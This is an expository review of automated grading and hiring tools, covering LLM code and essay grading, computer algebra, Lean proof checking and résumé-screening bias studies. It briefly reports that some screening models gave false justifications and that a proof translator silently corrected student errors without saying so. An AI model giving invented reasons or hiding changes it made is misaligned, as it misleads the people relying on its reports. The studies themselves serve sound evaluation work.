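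Tutors may themselves grade inconsistently. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) divided 28 people into seven groups of four to grade introductory Java assignments. Everyone in a group graded the same 40 assignments with the same rubric. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, average agreement was 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for readability, elegance and documentation. The researchers also included one assignment twice. Of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

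If two tutors' marks had a correlation of only 0.2, the calculation used for the GCSE examiners would give even a perfect grader a correlation of about √0.2, or 0.45, with each tutor. That is still far above any correlation consistent with the Canberra data, so inconsistent tutors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A technical fault may be part of it. The paper shows a tutor's comment praising the documentation and code beside a comment from the system that the code and text are missing. The comparison with human marks is good evidence that this system was not ready to grade, but it does not show that the tutors' marks were right, or whether the tests, the model or the surrounding software caused the mismatch.

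Models did much better on short answers with a specific rubric. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had three instructors and four models mark 1,200 exam answers consisting of Linux commands. A command with one missing option may deserve half the marks, but a program that looks for exact matches cannot award them. Gemini 3.0 Pro, when given the rubric, reached an agreement of 0.888 with the instructors' combined marks. This measure ignores any constant difference in strictness between the model and the instructors, but that difference was very small.

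All four models agreed more with the experts when given the rubric, whereas a rubric had made no real difference to Claude and GPT-5.4 on the undergraduate psychology essays. This is probably because the Linux rubric listed accepted answers and the deduction for each common mistake, which left less to judgement. Agreement still fell as the commands became more complex. Three experts marked every answer independently, so their marks are a more reliable reference than the Canberra tutors', though the experts could still share a habit such as being too lenient.

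In Jukiewicz (2025), *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, 18 models marked 6,081 answers from a Polish programming course. The best agreement with the teachers was only 0.470, although most models had an agreement above 0.8 with the models' majority mark. The teachers gave higher marks on average than any of the models. The marks alone don't show whether the teachers were too generous or the models too harsh. Running the students' programs would have settled many of the cases, whereas with essays the question might have to stay open.

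### Notebooks with no single correct result

Unit tests are little use when the right answer depends on a student's earlier choices. Suppose a student has to remove one input, such as the number of bedrooms, from a model that predicts house prices, then retrain it and explain how its accuracy changed. Several choices are reasonable, and each leads to a different accuracy and explanation.

*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a grader for programming notebooks, built at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, that runs no unit tests. A language model writes a rubric from the teacher's solution, then loosens any criterion that would accept only the teacher's approach, and staff check the result. The model grades linked questions together, reading the student's code, text, saved results and charts. It can therefore accept an unusual choice if later answers are consistent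 with it, and penalise a student who says they will remove the bedrooms variable but removes floor area instead.

On 130 question scores from five students' homework, two instructors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, and the automated grader agreed with them at 0.87 and 0.84. (Unlike QWK, this kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious.) Five students is a very small sample, and the instructors had also built the system, so their idea of a good answer may have matched the rubric they had approved.

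The researchers also had the system regrade 171 lab assignments that staff had marked in earlier terms. With GPT-4.1, the correlations between the system's marks and the staff's ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across the nine labs, which suggests that the system usually ranked students much as the staff did. Its marks were less dependable. On one lab test the correlation was 0.93, but the average difference from the staff's marks was 26 points out of 130, enough to change many grades.

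These comparisons use total marks, which combine routine and open-ended questions, so they do not show how well the system marks the open-ended answers it was meant for. The researchers leave agreement by question type to future work. They also report no comparison with an ordinary rubric, so it is unclear how much the loosened criteria and the linked questions helped.

The choice of model had a large effect on how consistent the grades were. When the researchers graded 23 students' homework five times with each model, GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5 gave only 13.0% the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. The researchers attribute this mainly to a setting that reduces randomness, which GPT-4.1 offers and the version of GPT-5 they used does not. In the live course of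 24 students, instructors reviewed every score before releasing it. Grading the whole class once with GPT-4.1 cost about $2.41, and grading it by hand would take an estimated ten hours, but the researchers did not measure how long the reviews took.

Tests could still do part of this work. The system reads the results saved in the notebook, which may come from an earlier version of the code. A simple symbolic test could rerun the notebook and check that it produces the same numbers. This would work whichever information the student had removed.

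### Employers' coding tests

Employers also screen applicants with short programming exercises, and unit tests work the same way there. Asha, Ben and Carla could equally be job applicants. None of these studies involved job applicants, though. Chandarana and Ramachandra's study comes closest because its short Python exercises resemble a basic screening test, but it compares a model with tests rather than with anyone's performance at work.

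The weaknesses of tests probably matter more in hiring than in grading. A student who fails a test can often correct the program and resubmit it, while a rejected applicant may never learn which test failed. A fixed cut-off makes this worse. For example, an applicant's program might average 75% across all the sets of tests an employer might reasonably write, when the cut-off is 70%. If the scores are normally distributed with the standard deviation of 10.1% that Clegg, Fraser and McMinn found, the applicant has about a 31% chance of rejection because of the choice of tests alone.

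Sending disagreements to a person would therefore be especially useful before an applicant is rejected. In 85% of the disagreements in the Codio data, the test failed a program that the model approved. Some of those were probably the model's mistakes, but an employer who reads such programs would also find applicants whom an overly strict test had failed. The employer has to read them before filling the job, because correcting the test and regrading everyone afterwards does not help applicants who have already been rejected.

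The exercise directly measures whether a student has learned to write a median function, which is what a teacher wants to know, but an employer wants to predict how well someone will work on large programs that other people have written and will have to maintain. Clear code matters more in that work, so Asha may be a weaker applicant than her perfect score suggests. Unit tests cannot measure clarity, and the graders in Messer and colleagues' study hardly agreed on it. An employer that wants to score clarity, with people or with a model, would first have to show that the scores are related to how well its hires do the job.

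## Mathematics graded with computer algebra, proof checkers and language models

Online mathematics quizzes usually check answers with a computer algebra system, a program that works with formulas as well as numbers. A unit test covers only the inputs the teacher chose, but a computer algebra system can often show that a student's formula equals the correct one for every value of x. This is enough to mark a final answer, but examiners also give marks for working, which is much harder to check by fixed rules.

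### Two correct answers to one integral

To compare a student's answer with the teacher's, the program turns each typed formula into a tree of operations, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If it gets 0, the answers are equal.

Suppose the question asks for the integral of 2 sin x cos x, meaning a function whose derivative (rate of change) is 2 sin x cos x. The teacher has stored the answer sin²x. A student who first rewrites the question as sin 2x gets −½ cos 2x. Since cos 2x = 1 − 2 sin²x,

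−½ cos 2x = sin²x − ½

The two answers differ by a constant, and the derivative of a constant is zero, so both are correct. A test of equality finds a difference of ½ and fails the student. A better test differentiates each answer and compares the result with the question:

- the derivative of sin²x is 2 sin x cos x
- the derivative of −½ cos 2x is sin 2x, which equals 2 sin x cos x

STACK, an online system for mathematics exercises, has a test for integrals that accepts a student's answer if its derivative matches that of the teacher's answer. Many teachers want students to end the integral with "+ C", which stands for any constant. Differentiating removes the C, so answers with and without it both pass, and a teacher who requires it has to add a separate rule. According to STACK's documentation, a fully general test is very difficult to make, partly because students write the constant in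 different ways.

An equality test can also accept answers it should reject. A student asked to factorise x² − 4x − 5 could type the same expression back in, and it would equal the correct answer. STACK's *Answer tests* therefore lists separate tests of form, such as whether an answer is factored or has three decimal places.

### When the computer cannot tell

Simplifying the difference does not always work. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every formula built from a few ordinary ingredients such as sines and absolute values, whether the formula equals zero everywhere. His proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number to turn any polynomial equation into a formula that equals zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no whole-number solutions. A program that could always recognise such formulas could therefore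 determine which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this for every polynomial equation.

Classroom exercises rarely come near this limit, and the failures are more mundane. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives an example in which SymPy, a free computer algebra system, did not recognise −4in and −4ni as equal. The letters were in a different order, and one answer used a special formatting command for the i.

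Another way to compare formulas is to put in numbers. The two answers to the integral differ by ½ at x = 0, x = π/4 and x = π/2, which is consistent with a constant difference. A single clear mismatch would prove that the difference is not constant. Agreement at a few points is usually only strong evidence, but for polynomials it can be proof. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so any two that agree at four are identical. Testing sin(πx) only at whole numbers would suggest that it is always zero, and using random decimals avoids this mistake.

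*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that samples numbers in this way to check an AI model's calculations while the model is still writing. The system interrupts the model only if a check fails, and lets the model continue if the check takes too long or SymPy cannot evaluate the formula. A grader could use a similar rule and send the answers it cannot check to a teacher.

### Marks for working

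A check of only the final answer gives zero both to a student who made one sign error and to a student who guessed wrong. In the talk *Proof*, STACK's creator, Sangwin (2019), estimated that STACK could award only 18% of the marks in a set of International Baccalaureate papers exactly as the mark scheme required, and 36% in a Scottish exam. The International Baccalaureate figure rose to 61% if the computer could also either give the method marks that a correct answer implies or check the working line by line, whichever covered more of the question.

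In line-by-line checking, the computer tests whether each equation has the same solutions as the one before. Suppose a student makes a sign error while solving x² − 4x − 5 = 0:

| Correct working | Student's working | Check of the student's line |
|---|---|---|
| x² − 4x − 5 = 0 | x² − 4x − 5 = 0 | |
| (x + 1)(x − 5) = 0 | (x − 1)(x + 5) = 0 | Does not follow |
| x = −1 or x = 5 | x = 1 or x = −5 | Follows from the line above |

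The final answer is wrong, but the last step is right, and many mark schemes would give credit for it. Examiners call this follow-through, or error carried forward. According to STACK's *Getting started with equivalence reasoning*, the system can check such working for basic polynomials, very simple inequalities and simple simultaneous equations, but has no general support for logarithms or trigonometry.

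The check shows that the last line follows from the one before it, but not that it deserves a mark. Another student might miscopy the equation as x² = 0 and conclude that x = 0. That work also has one false step followed by a valid one, but the student has avoided the whole problem. Someone has to judge how much of the intended task is left after the mistake.

Language models are not good at judging how serious a mathematical error is. In an example from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a small numerical slip and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the substitution had invalidated the calculations that depended on it.

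*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger test. Four models marked 224 real high-school exam answers using a reference solution and a step-by-step mark scheme. The best model matched the expert's mark on 38% of the answers. A second person re-marked 50 of them and matched the expert on 82%. That person was never off by two marks or more, whereas every model was off by that much on at least 26%. The most common problem in Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors was its handling of calculation mistakes, after which it often gave follow-through credit that the student had not earned.

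The models were better at marking AI-written solutions to the same 14 problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 68% of those, compared with 38% of the students' answers. Researchers often test mathematics graders on AI-written solutions because these are easy to produce, and the results may overstate the graders' accuracy in a school.

### Dividing the work between a model and computer algebra

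A language model and a computer algebra system could grade the work together. The model would turn the student's working into a list of formulas, and the algebra system would check each line. The model, or a person, would then apply the mark scheme. For the sign error above, the algebra system would show that the second line is wrong and that the third follows from it. The model would not have to multiply out any brackets and would only have to decide how many marks to give.

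Some AI researchers already use parts of this method. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), a model writes a SymPy script for each calculation in a solution and runs it before giving a score. The grading instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) require a model to check a solution's claimed equalities with SymPy. Both systems grade AI-written solutions, so it is still unclear how well the method works on students' answers.

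The algebra system can check only the formulas that the model gives it. If the model copies the student's incorrect (x − 1)(x + 5) as (x + 1)(x − 5), the system will accept the line.

Such misreadings are common with handwriting. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographs of students' work from two courses at the University of Illinois. Each rubric was a list of items that a solution either met or did not. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, agreed with the instructors on 95% of the items, and 87% of its errors came from misreading. Its mistakes favoured students 2.5 times as often as they hurt them. When photographs were blurred or rotated, it sometimes read a correct answer that the student had not written.

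The model may have taken some of those answers from the teacher's solution, which was in its prompt. Having one model transcribe the work without seeing the solution, and another grade it, would prevent this. But Levine and colleagues cite earlier results in which a single model doing both jobs was more accurate, so separating them could introduce more errors than it prevents.

Transcribing handwriting more accurately will not fix every grading error. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied handwritten homework from a course on electrical circuits. The best model made at least one mistake in 38% of its transcriptions, though only 7.6% of the mistakes affected the grading. GPT-5.1, grading from these transcriptions, made exactly the same deductions as the experts on 74.3% of solutions. With transcriptions corrected by experts, the figure was 74.5%, compared with 81.3% for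 a graduate teaching assistant. Most of the remaining disagreement was about what the mistakes were and how many marks to deduct for them. Levine and colleagues' models had an easier task, since they only had to classify each item as present or absent.

### Pen-and-paper tests in Brussels

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete trial in a real course. A model helped mark six short tests in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Each test gave students ten minutes for two exercises. The stakes were low, because the six tests together could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

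Software cut the answer boxes out of the scanned sheets and removed anything that identified the student. GPT-5.1 then marked each answer five times, using a worked solution and a detailed grading key. The highest of the five scores became the provisional mark, so that an occasional harsh score would not count against the student. A person then reviewed the answer, all five scores and the model's explanations, and accepted or changed the mark.

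The grading key took the most work. An early version gave four points out of ten for "factoring correctly" in a question about limits, and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that did not help solve the problem. The researchers replaced such instructions with small steps worth two or three points each, and listed alternative methods that students might use.

Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without the model's suggestions. Marking with the model took 23.3% less time on average, but with so few graders the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.1% to 40.5%. In two of the twelve comparisons the grader was slower with the model, and both times the grader had marked with the model first. The 23.3% excludes the time spent writing and revising grading keys, which a department would recover only if it had many scripts or reused the questions.

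Graders who used the model usually agreed with it closely, but they had seen its score before giving their own. In the fairer comparison, where graders marked by hand, two graders typically differed from each other by one point out of ten, and from the model by about as much. However, the model made large errors in about 3% of cases, and differences between graders did not reach that size.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tried to find these errors by looking for answers on which the five runs disagreed, but no threshold for disagreement worked reliably. A model can make the same error in all five runs, so a person still had to look at every answer. People may also miss such errors once they have seen the model's mark.

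Having people check only the answers on which the computer is unsure can still leave them with most of the marking. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reviews a study of GPT-5 on a calculus exam taken by 342 students at ETH Zurich. The model's marks accounted for 85% of the variation in the teaching assistants' marks. A cautious filter raised this to 95% but left people to mark about 70% of the items.

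### Strict and lenient graders

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by having them mark 28 students' answers to a seven-question exam in discrete mathematics, which covers topics such as sets, proofs and algorithms. The first prompt required complete justification and was too harsh, so the researchers wrote a second one that told the models to give credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation.

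The lenient prompt reduced the average error of every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total exam mark fell from 12.7 to 8.0 marks. This is still large, because the reported figures imply that only about 30 marks separated the best student from the worst. The correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 students, that drop could be chance, but a lower average error does not guarantee a better ranking. Even the best combinations of model and prompt matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of answers.

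Proofs are also hard to grade because each part may depend on the one before. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem from a computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded every answer.

| Agreement on the quality of the solution | Two assistants | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
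|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Last part | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| All five parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |

The model often found real mistakes but judged them more severely than the assistants did. It also took marks off when students left out steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when their method differed from the instructor's. o3-mini is a small model from early 2025, so current models may well do better. But part of the problem was that nobody had told the model which steps students could leave out, and the teacher would have to write these conventions down for any model.

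The same strictness was more welcome in feedback. Other assistants ranked anonymous comments on the students' work, and they put the model's comments first about as often as the graduate assistants' (28 and 25 times out of 81). But they found the model's comments too long when the answer was already correct.

o3-mini was too strict about these proofs, while Gemini 3 Pro was often too generous with follow-through marks in the high-school exams. A university therefore cannot correct for models in general by adding or subtracting a few marks.

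### What a proof checker certifies

Most of a proof is argument, which a computer algebra system cannot check. A proof checker such as Lean can, if someone first writes the proof in its formal language. The author states the theorem and supplies the steps, which Lean turns into applications of basic logical rules. A small core program, the kernel, then verifies each application. If the proof has a gap, Lean rejects it, even if the theorem is true. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model found it.

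A simple example is the proof that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers from 0 up. A student can prove it by induction, which means showing that it holds for b = 0, and that if it holds for some number d, it also holds for d + 1. In the second part, she simplifies one side to (a + d) + 1 and the other to (d + a) + 1. She then has to use the assumption that a + d = d + a. If she declares the two sides equal without using it, she has left out the most important step, and Lean will reject a faithful translation of her proof.

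If a student writes her proof in English, a language model has to translate it before the proof checker Lean can check it. If the model adds a step she left out, Lean will certify a proof she did not write. If the model garbles a correct step, Lean will reject the proof and she may lose marks she earned. Lean cannot detect either mistake because it receives only the translation, so someone still has to compare the translation with what the student wrote.

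Translation was the main weakness of an early system for checking students' proofs. In *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), a model translated proofs about basic arithmetic one step at a time, with an instructor's solution as a guide. It translated every step faithfully in only 18% of the correct proofs. In 30% of the incorrect proofs, it translated everything up to the mistake faithfully and then produced an error at the right place. About half of the steps it got wrong were copied from the instructor's solution. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers wrote the "student" proofs themselves.

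By October 2026, several of the same researchers had a much better system and had tried it in an advanced linear algebra course. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 students submitted 137 proofs, including revised attempts. One model writes each of a student's claims in Lean, and another tries to prove it. The system then translates the Lean back into English without access to the student's text, so that the student can compare the translation with the original without reading Lean.

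| Experts' view of the student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

Translation was about ten times as likely to go wrong on the incorrect steps, where a grader most needs it to be right. In 12 cases, the system corrected a small error without reporting it. For example, a student might leave out a transpose (an operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns) and so multiply matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean would not accept such a statement, so the translating model revised it until Lean did, which removed the student's error. The students noticed most of the unfaithful translations but missed three, usually because a green mark beside the step suggested that nothing was wrong.

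The system also rejected about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, most often because the student took an unusual approach and the proving model could not find a proof. An average proof has about eight steps, so these small risks add up. The system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and marked another four as incomplete.

LeanSide gives feedback rather than grades, but its results suggest that an exam board should not treat a rejection as a fail. The board could accept proofs that Lean verifies, once someone has confirmed the translation, and have people mark the rest. Human markers would have had to mark up to 96 of the 137 proofs in this study, though the share would probably be lower for finished exam answers than for drafts.

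Better proving models would reject fewer correct steps, but they might also prove a conclusion that the student stated without any argument, and Lean would verify that proof. Guo and colleagues therefore count how many of the rubric's steps the model had to supply. If it supplied more than two, the system treats the student's proof as incomplete. They based this limit on what they thought students in that course should write out, and a teacher of first-year students might well allow no missing steps.

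## Résumé screening tested with pairs of constructed résumés

A teacher can check a model's grade for a program by running the program, but an employer has no such test for a hiring decision. An employer who hires ten of 200 applicants learns how those ten perform but not how the other 190 would have performed, so the employer won't find out if the model ranked the best applicant 150th. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because results exist only for the people an earlier decision selected.

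Most tests of screening models therefore use a substitute for ground truth, such as recruiters' ratings or past hires. A model can match these by repeating the recruiters' mistakes and prejudices. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants would help, as random audits do with essays, but interviewers misjudge people too. Companies that sell screening software have published little evidence of their own. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 18 vendors of pre-employment tests, only one of which had published validation studies.

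Castleman and colleagues at Princeton cannot know which of two real people would make the better engineer, so they construct the applicants. They write two résumés that differ only in one qualification the employer asked for, so it is clear which should win.

### Building pairs with a known answer

The team collected 186 job advertisements, mostly for technology jobs. A language model listed each job's required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé with exactly the required ones. It then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. For example, suppose a bookkeeping job requires two years' experience and knowledge of payroll software, and prefers fluent Spanish. The base résumé has the experience and the software knowledge. Adding Spanish makes a stronger résumé, and removing the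 payroll software makes a weaker one.

For pairs of equally qualified applicants, the model reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications. The researchers then added a sign of race and gender to each copy, either implicit, such as a name common among Black women, or explicit, such as an award from an association for professionals of one group. This produced 6,809 pairs in all. Nine models compared the two résumés in each pair and could choose either applicant or abstain.

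The researchers scored the models on two measures:

Criterion validity = (1/|S|) Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺]

Discriminant validity = (1/|E|) Σ 1[P(a, b) = neither]

S is the set of unequal pairs, each with a stronger applicant c⁺ and a weaker one c⁻. E is the set of equal pairs, each with applicants a and b. P is the model's choice, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger applicant, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it picks neither.

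Psychologists who study hiring normally use "criterion validity" to mean the relationship between a test score and later performance at work. Castleman and colleagues' measure is narrower. A score of 96% means that the model nearly always picks the applicant with more of the listed qualifications, who may not be the better worker.

### How nine models did

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, two apart | Correct, three apart | Abstained between equals |
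|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |
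| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |

The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude wrote, and the higher one for résumés that Gemini wrote. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average criterion validity of 96%. It was noticeably less accurate when only one qualification separated the applicants, which is probably common among serious candidates for the same job. Newer models are now available and may well do better.

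Most of the errors were abstentions. The typical model chose the weaker applicant in 7% of its errors. Claude's share was also 7%, so it chose the weaker applicant in about three pairs in 1,000. If a person reviews the pairs on which a model abstains, the abstentions take up the reviewer's time but do little harm to applicants.

Many screening systems have to produce a ranking, though, so something else must break the tie. Suppose an employer picks one of 16 applicants through a knockout, and the best applicant has exactly one more qualification than each rival she meets. If Claude is right on 90% of such pairs and a coin flip decides whenever it abstains, she has a nearly 95% chance of winning each round but only about an 80% chance of winning all four.

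The two measures should be read together, because a program that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity but a criterion validity of zero. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent at treating equally qualified applicants equally, but it also abstained on about 30% of the pairs in which one applicant was better. Gemma 3 12B usually found the stronger applicant, but it also picked a winner in most pairs of equally qualified applicants.

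When models chose between equal candidates, some gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had much the same format. The models abstained less often when the signs of race and gender were explicit. With names alone, they wrongly preferred each of the four groups at a rate between 10% and 12%. With explicit signs, the rate was 14% for White men and between 22% and 25% for the other three groups. However, an award from an association for White men would look odd on a résumé, so the explicit signs may not be equally neutral for every group. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

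Some of the answers counted as errors are also debatable. In one pair, the stronger résumé differed by a sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models treated the two as equivalent, as many recruiters would. In another, the job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. An applicant with enough experience would meet that requirement without a degree.

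Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method in *Can AI Judge You?* to construct 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and asked 15 experts in those fields to check them. The experts' average agreement with the intended order was 81%, so even a constructed ground truth is less certain than the output of a sorting program.

Constructed résumés are probably easier to judge than real ones. Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymous résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit, adding and removing qualifications as before. Criterion validity fell by an average of nine percentage points across the models. It fell from 97% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 94% to 87% for GPT-5. The models' ranking stayed about the same, so the method looks more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a given model will be right.

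### Testing how the output changes

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It checks whether a program's output follows a rule about how it should change when the input changes, so testers don't need to know the correct output, as they would for an ordinary unit test. For example, shuffling a list of a million numbers must leave the median unchanged, and adding 10 to every number must raise it by exactly 10. A program that breaks either rule is faulty, even if nobody knows the true median.

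Castleman and colleagues test résumé screeners against two rules. Adding a relevant qualification must make an applicant win, and changing an irrelevant detail must make no difference. These rules can expose a bad screener, but passing them doesn't show that a screener is good. A program that simply counted the advertised qualifications, and recognised each of them in any wording, would score 100% on both measures even though it treated a nursing licence and a passion for teamwork as equally important.

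The method also covers only a small share of an employer's choices, because it can compare two applicants only if one of them has every relevant qualification that the other has. Suppose a job lists *n* qualifications and each applicant has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. The probability that the method can compare two applicants is

P(comparable) = 2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

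At least one applicant has every qualification the other has in 34% of pairs when there are six qualifications, and in 11% when there are ten. In the other 89% of pairs with ten qualifications, each applicant has something the other lacks, and someone has to decide which matters more.

Symbolic checks can still help an employer with the facts about an applicant. A program can look up a nurse's licence number in the official register, or add up the time spent in previous jobs to see whether it comes to three years. It can also test the model by changing the name on a résumé, resubmitting it and comparing the two results. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests building metamorphic tests of this kind into standard audits. An employer could also run the test on every applicant and have a person read any résumé whose result changes with the name. These programs cannot determine whether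 three years at a small charity prepared someone better for the job than five years at a bank.

A name test also needs a control, because a model may give different results for the same résumé on different runs. If 5% of decisions change when the employer resubmits the résumés unchanged, and 5% also change when it replaces only the names, the names probably made no difference.

Deleting names before screening would make this test unnecessary, but the experiments in *Beyond the Name* (2026) recovered applicants' ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names. This does not prove that background affects decisions, but a screener could pass every name test and still treat people differently because of their schools, clubs or languages.

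### Scores, yes-or-no answers and comparisons

Roy and colleagues had four open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) judge the same résumés in six formats. Scores out of 100 responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no answers did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the applicant lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when the applicant gained three preferred ones. When it had to answer yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version every time.

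Employers that use scores still have to choose a cut-off. The researchers looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions, and it ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An employer that switches models and keeps the old cut-off could therefore unintentionally change who gets an interview.

When the researchers asked about each qualification separately, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they were also worse at detecting missing ones. With three required qualifications removed, detection ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. This is a serious weakness in a screener whose main job is to find applicants who do not meet the requirements. A checklist of required documents would partly address it.

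When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one much more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders and calling it a tie if the results differ. Randomising the order, as Castleman and colleagues did, is enough for measuring a model's average accuracy, but an individual applicant can still lose because her résumé came first.

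### Changing only the name

Economists tested employers by swapping the names on résumés long before anyone tested language models this way. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with typically White names got 50% more calls from employers in Boston and Chicago than applicants with typically Black names and matching résumés. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points between applicants at the same employer.

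The best-known early result for language models was much worse. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan added 80 names to real résumés and used language models to rank the résumés for jobs in nine occupations. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. They also report that in some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every case.

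The three models tested were embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software then ranks the résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job advertisement. Some search tools work this way, but the result is only weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave when it reads a résumé and answers a question about it.

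*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models of the second kind on 24,024 pairs of constructed applicants, four pairs for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to a telephone interview.

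Only pairs with a split decision affect the gap between the groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, seven significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The other six had gaps that were close to zero or too small to remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

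| Model | Gap in points (+ favours White names) | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Pairs with a split decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
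| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

The last column usually gets too little attention. GPT-oss-120b looks fairer than Gemma 4 31B by average gap, but its answer changed with the name in five times as many pairs. It said yes to only 13% of applicants. In about 62% of the pairs where at least one applicant got an interview, the other, with the same record, was turned down. These reversals nearly cancel out between the groups, so they barely affect the average gap, but they still harm the applicants who are rejected.

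Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the models to give the most probable answer each time, which reduces random variation but does not always remove it. They did not submit the same applicant twice, so their results don't show how many decisions would have changed even with the same name.

Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames common among officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other Indian surnames, and found no significant difference on average. But after two qualifications were removed from a surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek scored it 30 under the name "Rahul Damor" and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari". In another case, the applicant with the surname from the disadvantaged group scored 23 points higher. The researchers chose these examples for being extreme, so they do not show how often such gaps occur.

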